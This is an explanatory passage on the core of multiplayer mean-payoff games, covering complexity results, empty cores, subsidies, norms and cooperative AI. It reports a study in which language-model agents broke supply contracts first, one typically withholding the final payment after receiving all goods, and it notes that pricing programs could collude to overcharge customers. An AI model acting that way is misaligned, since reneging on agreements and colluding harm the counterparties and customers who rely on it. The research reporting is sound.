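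The printed translation for non-emptiness should produce a game with an empty core whenever the formula is false. But "for all y there is a z such that (y ∨ z) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z)" is false, and the resulting game still has a core outcome. Choosing the literal y leads to a copy of the three-player game with an empty core. Suppose the play goes there and gives its players P, Q and R payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. P, the player who chooses the clause and the player who chooses the literal already get the most they can, so they will not join a deviation. The two choosers can also stop everyone else from gaining. If a coalition includes a player tied to z, the choosers pick y again, which gives that player the same payoff as before. If it consists only of Q, R or both, the choosers keep the play at a z-literal, where Q and R get 0.

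The repair for Dominated extends to checking whether the core is non-empty. Players join a deviation only if their current payoff is low, so the choice of profile can encode one more set of variables. A three-player cycle of competing offers can make all other outcomes unstable.

For beneficial deviations, the printed proof starts from the question of whether several automata accept a common word. But a fixed profile produces only one play, so the game can't try different words. Simulating a computer with limited memory works instead. Each memory cell is a player, and the game state records the program's current step and the cell it is reading. That cell's player announces the content and updates it. One extra player can leave at the start and get 1 forever, but under the fixed profile this player lets the program run. Everybody then gets 0 unless the program accepts its input, after which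 everybody gets 1. So there is a beneficial deviation exactly when the program does not accept.

### How the core compares with Nash equilibrium

Steeples, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2021), in *Mean-Payoff Games with ω-Regular Specifications*, had already settled several of these questions for memoryless strategies. They had no general upper bound for E-Core, but the 2024 paper gives one. A dash in the table means that these papers give no bound.

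| Question | Core, finite memory | Core, memoryless | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a coalition beat payoffs x? | Σ₂-complete | – | – |
| Is there a beneficial deviation from a given profile? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | – |
| Is a given profile stable? | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete | in P for memoryless profiles |
| Is any profile stable? | Σ₃-complete | in Σ₂ | NP-complete |
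| Does some stable outcome satisfy an LTL property? | PSPACE-complete | – | PSPACE-complete |
| Do all stable outcomes satisfy an LTL property? | PSPACE-complete | – | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some stable outcome satisfy a GR(1) property? | Σ₃-complete | in Σ₂ | NP-complete |
| Do all stable outcomes satisfy a GR(1) property? | Π₃-complete | in Π₂ | coNP-complete |

(P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.)

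Memoryless strategies make the problems easier because a coalition's strategy is then a short certificate. Najib finds the same contrast for what one coalition can guarantee, a problem that is NP-complete for memoryless strategies and coNP-complete for finite-memory ones. But the memoryless column is for a different problem, since deviations must be memoryless too. If the two robots disagree forever and earn nothing, no memoryless deviation helps both, because without memory they can serve only one task. This profile therefore counts as stable in the memoryless setting.

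For Nash equilibrium, only single players deviate, and one number describes the worst that the others can do to a player from a given state. No single number does this for a coalition, because hurting one member may mean sparing another, so checking the core needs more layers of choice. With LTL properties, the difference in complexity disappears because finding a suitable play already needs PSPACE.

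All these bounds are relative to the size of the game, which can be enormous. A full transition table has an entry for every combination of actions. Steeples and colleagues calculate a size of 429,981,696 for a warehouse with four robots. They can describe the same warehouse with 52 short commands. But for such compact descriptions, finding a Nash equilibrium with a given property is EXPTIME-hard, so it provably needs exponential time in the worst case. The hardness results for the core also rely on games with many players and a short description. Such games are possible if the available actions depend on the state, as in Najib's version of the model, because most states can then offer only one player a choice.

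### When the core is empty

If a game has an empty core, every core outcome vacuously satisfies both φ and "not φ". A positive answer to A-Core is therefore informative only once a separate test has shown that the core is non-empty. For LTL properties, this test does not raise the complexity class, because it is in Σ₃, which lies within PSPACE.

Subgame-perfect equilibria, profiles that remain Nash equilibria after every possible history, raise the same difficulty, because some mean-payoff games have none. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, therefore proposes checking the property against all responses that are as rational as possible. In *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026), this means allowing players to pass up gains of up to ε, with ε large enough for such equilibria to exist. A smallest such ε exists and has a short description. Checking whether a given player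 always gets more than some threshold in these equilibria is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP.

These papers don't give the corresponding test for the core, but the three-player game with an empty core shows what it would look like. At each of its three end states, some pair can guarantee both members a gain of 1, and no coalition can guarantee all its members more. If the players stay in the start state, a pair can guarantee both members a gain of 2. The smallest ε that works is therefore 1, and the test would check φ at the three end states.

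## What the results offer cooperative AI

Gutierrez and colleagues say their results are relevant to cooperative AI, which studies agents who can communicate and gain from working together even though their goals differ. They argue that Nash equilibrium may be the wrong test for such agents because it considers only players who act alone. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the players choose only once and the result is permanent, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

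The core, by contrast, excludes mutual defection, because the players can raise their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each by switching to cooperation together. It includes mutual cooperation, because no outcome gives both players more than 3 and a player who defects can be sure of only 1.

The example is less clear-cut if the players face the dilemma again in every round. Each can then threaten to defect forever after the other's first defection, which makes permanent cooperation a Nash equilibrium. But permanent defection is still an equilibrium too, so the main argument for the core in repeated play is that it rules out bad plans like this one.

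### What a designer could ask

A designer who can write down the game could ask whether a given plan is stable, whether any plan is, and whether some or all stable outcomes have a desired property. A more basic question is what a group can guarantee whatever everyone else does. Najib illustrates this with the warehouse, where the two payoffs measure the service to two production lines. The designer wants one joint policy that keeps serving both lines and gives each an average of at least 1/3, however the other traffic behaves.

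The robots can achieve this by always agreeing and alternating between the two loading bays. If the traffic blocks them at every chance, the play repeats m, c, l, m, c, r, where c is the recovery state. Over these six steps, each line gains 4 from its delivery and loses 2 from the two recoveries, so it averages 1/3 per step. No policy can guarantee both lines more than 1/3, because against this traffic every delivery takes at least three steps and adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the lines' combined total, so their averages add up to at most 2/3.

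As in the game without traffic, the robots need memory for this, and two memory states are enough.

This guarantee concerns what the robots can do, which may be all a company that owns both of them needs. The core becomes relevant when the robots have different owners, each of whom would rather serve their own line.

### Can agents bind themselves?

Gutierrez and colleagues make the strong assumption that players can enter binding agreements, and they explicitly leave out how. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the inability to make credible promises or threats as an important cause of failed cooperation, even among agents with complete information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players would cooperate if one of them could commit to cooperating exactly when the other does, because the other would then be choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual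 defection.

All known ways of making commitments have gaps, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several. Legal contracts are expensive to enforce and don't cover every case. Reputation requires patient players and accurate monitoring. Programs can show each other their source code before they interact, but this fails if the code is too opaque to inspect fully or if someone can change it afterwards. Cryptographic commitment devices already coordinate trading algorithms with millions to billions of dollars at stake. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) uses them to illustrate the security problems that cooperative AI may face.

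Language-model agents often break agreements that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), three recent models acted as customers or suppliers in 11-week supply contracts. Their partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as they did. The models were told to maximise their own payoff, and they broke the contract first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the final payment once it had all the goods. Prompts that forbade breaking the contract first or described a continuing relationship reduced the range to 2.8–13.1%, but also reduced the models' payoffs.

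The core does not cover deviations partway through a plan, such as withholding the last payment. It is therefore the right test for these agents only if something enforces the contract until the end.

Enforcing contracts can help language models cooperate. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour, and each player starts with no chips of the other's colour. When code carried out the contracts the players had negotiated, their joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum, averaged over six models. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% without contracts, and 46% when a third model had to work out from the conversation what the players had agreed. These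 games have two players, and Wyse and colleagues leave larger coalitions for later work.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a stricter mechanism. A third party that both sides trust runs a program that checks a formal proof before allowing any of an agent's actions. The program can hold a payment until the supplier proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the customer again. This would prevent the breach typical of GPT-5.6 Sol, if the parties can state formally what counts as complete.

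The core assumes that *every* group can bind its members, so even perfect enforcement of one plan would not meet that assumption. If some groups cannot bind their members, the core is too strict, and a plan outside it may be stable in practice. If every group can, so can groups that the designer would rather keep apart. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call credible commitment "dual-use" because it also enables extortion and brinkmanship.

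### What the model leaves out

The algorithms need every player's rewards and a finite game, written out in full, in which nothing is random and every player sees the current state. The supply contracts don't fit this model because prices and spoilage are random, only the supplier sees its stock, and each side has private information about its costs or preferences. Language models also don't come with a table of rewards, so a designer would have to guess what they or their owners want.

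Hidden information is especially hard to add because mean-payoff games with imperfect information are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve them all. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest extending their work to the decidable cases.

A designer can represent chance as an extra player, as Najib does with the traffic, but the core is then cautious about chance only when judging deviations. Deviators have to allow for the worst traffic, while the agreed plan also fixes what the traffic does and can assume the best. Suppose each robot has its own payoff and the traffic has no preferences. The plan in which the aisle is always clear and the robots alternate is then in the core and gives each robot a payoff of 1, although the robots can guarantee themselves only 1/3 each. A designer who needs a payoff guaranteed whatever the traffic does has to check that separately.

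### Fairness and people outside the game

A stable plan need not be fair, as the two-robot outcome (1/2, 0) shows, and it need not be good for anyone who is not a player. If two pricing programs are the only players, a plan to overcharge all their customers can be in the core.

Designers have to write such concerns into the property they check. For the two robots, GF l ∧ GF r is a weak requirement, because a plan can meet it while serving one robot only once in a million rounds. The search step of Algorithm 4 already handles conditions on long-run averages, so a designer could also require an average of at least 1/5 for each robot. The remaining stable outcomes would range from (1/5, 3/10) to (3/10, 1/5). A designer could also attach another number to each state to measure the effect on bystanders. Najib's logic allows such system-level quantities, for example energy consumption and social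 welfare.

However, a positive answer to E-Core means only that *some* stable outcome meets the condition. The agents may settle on a different one.

### When nothing is stable

If the core is empty, a designer can try to change the game. Gutierrez and colleagues mention subsidies and norms as ways to do this but leave both to future work. Earlier research had developed these methods for Nash equilibrium.

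*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) introduces an outside principal who can add a subsidy, a non-negative whole number, to any player's reward at any state. The principal wants the play to satisfy an LTL or GR(1) property, and the subsidies must total no more than a fixed budget. *Weak implementation* requires at least one Nash equilibrium of the new game to satisfy the property. *Strong implementation* requires the new game to have an equilibrium and all its equilibria to satisfy the property. Deciding whether a suitable subsidy scheme exists is PSPACE-complete for LTL in both versions. For GR(1), it is NP-complete in the weak version and Σ₂-complete in the strong one.

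The budget counts each subsidy once, however often the play visits the state. If the play stays at a subsidized state forever, the principal pays the subsidy in every round. If the play never visits the state, the subsidy still uses up budget, but the principal never pays it. A later paper, *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (2024), replaces the temporal property with the goal of raising the system's average payoff, including in the worst equilibrium.

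The three-player game with an empty core shows how subsidies could work for coalitions. When Gutierrez and colleagues change every player's reward in the start state from −1 to 1, they in effect give each player a subsidy of 2, or 6 in total. A single extra unit for player 3, at the end state that pays (2, 1, 0), is enough to make the core non-empty. Players 2 and 3 would both have gained by leaving together for (0, 2, 1), but player 3 now gets 1 either way and has no reason to join. Player 1 already has the highest payoff in the game, and neither of the others can guarantee more than 1 alone. The outcome (2, 1, 1) is therefore in the core.

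Norms restrict what agents may do instead of paying them. Perelli (2019), in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, models a norm as a finite-state machine that tracks the play and disables certain actions in each round. In one example, two agents exchange files by uploading them bit by bit, and the designer wants to prevent simultaneous downloads. The norm blocks agent 1's uploads in odd rounds and agent 2's in even rounds. No Nash equilibrium then includes simultaneous downloads, but in one equilibrium neither agent ever uploads anything, so the norm doesn't guarantee that the files arrive.

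A norm that may disable any action can leave the agents only one possible play, so it can enforce any property that some play satisfies. Perelli therefore also studies how to find low-cost norms, where each restriction has a cost that is counted either once or every time the norm uses it.

Perelli's agents have win-or-lose goals, but a norm can also give the three-player game a stable outcome. If the norm forbids player 3 from choosing H in the start state, players 2 and 3 can no longer force (0, 2, 1), and (2, 1, 0) becomes stable.

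| Change to the game | Only stable payoffs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody gets 2 more in the start state | (1, 1, 1) | 6 per round |
| Player 3 gets 1 more at one end state | (2, 1, 1) | 1 per round |
| Player 3 may not choose H | (2, 1, 0) | no payments |

The norm costs the principal nothing, but it leaves player 3 worse off by removing the option that gave player 3 bargaining power. With the smaller subsidy, the principal pays player 3 not to use that option.

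### How far this is from use

The 2024 paper contains proofs and algorithms but no implementation or experiments. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* mentions a few software tools for rational verification, which had until then assumed players who act alone, and discusses using model checkers for its own concepts. Model checking is easier with win-or-lose goals, because an existing logic can express that version of the core. For mean payoffs, Gutierrez and colleagues hope that describing the core by inequalities will let verification tools use linear programming solvers.

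Some experiments have studied coalitions of language models, but they use a different notion of stability. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents form groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round the agents considered whether to stay in their group or switch, and one of them could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

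Guo and colleagues ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. They counted a division as Nash-stable if no single agent preferred to join another group or be alone. When they only asked the agents for their preferences, 41.8% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable division. The rate was 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 73.2% with a prompt that led the agents through each group's skills, expected performance and coordination costs. With that last prompt, the rate fell from 82.3% for four agents to 57.2% for ten.

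These rates depend on the agents' stated preferences, which do not fit the study's payoff formula. The formula takes the best score in the group for each skill, averages these scores, subtracts a coordination cost that grows with group size, and divides the result equally among the members. With the published skill scores, every agent gets at least 0.51 alone, under 0.20 in any pair and even less in a larger group. The only stable division would be all six agents working alone, but the groups had about two members on average. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents settled on groups they said they didn't want to leave, even though most would have earned more alone.

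Guo and colleagues also define core stability, but they report no rate for it. A division into groups is core-stable if no set of agents could all do better by forming a new group. An agent's payoff depends only on who is in its own group, so the other agents can't affect the payoffs of a group that breaks away. In a mean-payoff game, the core consists of strategy profiles rather than divisions into groups, and a coalition that deviates has to account for how the other agents respond.
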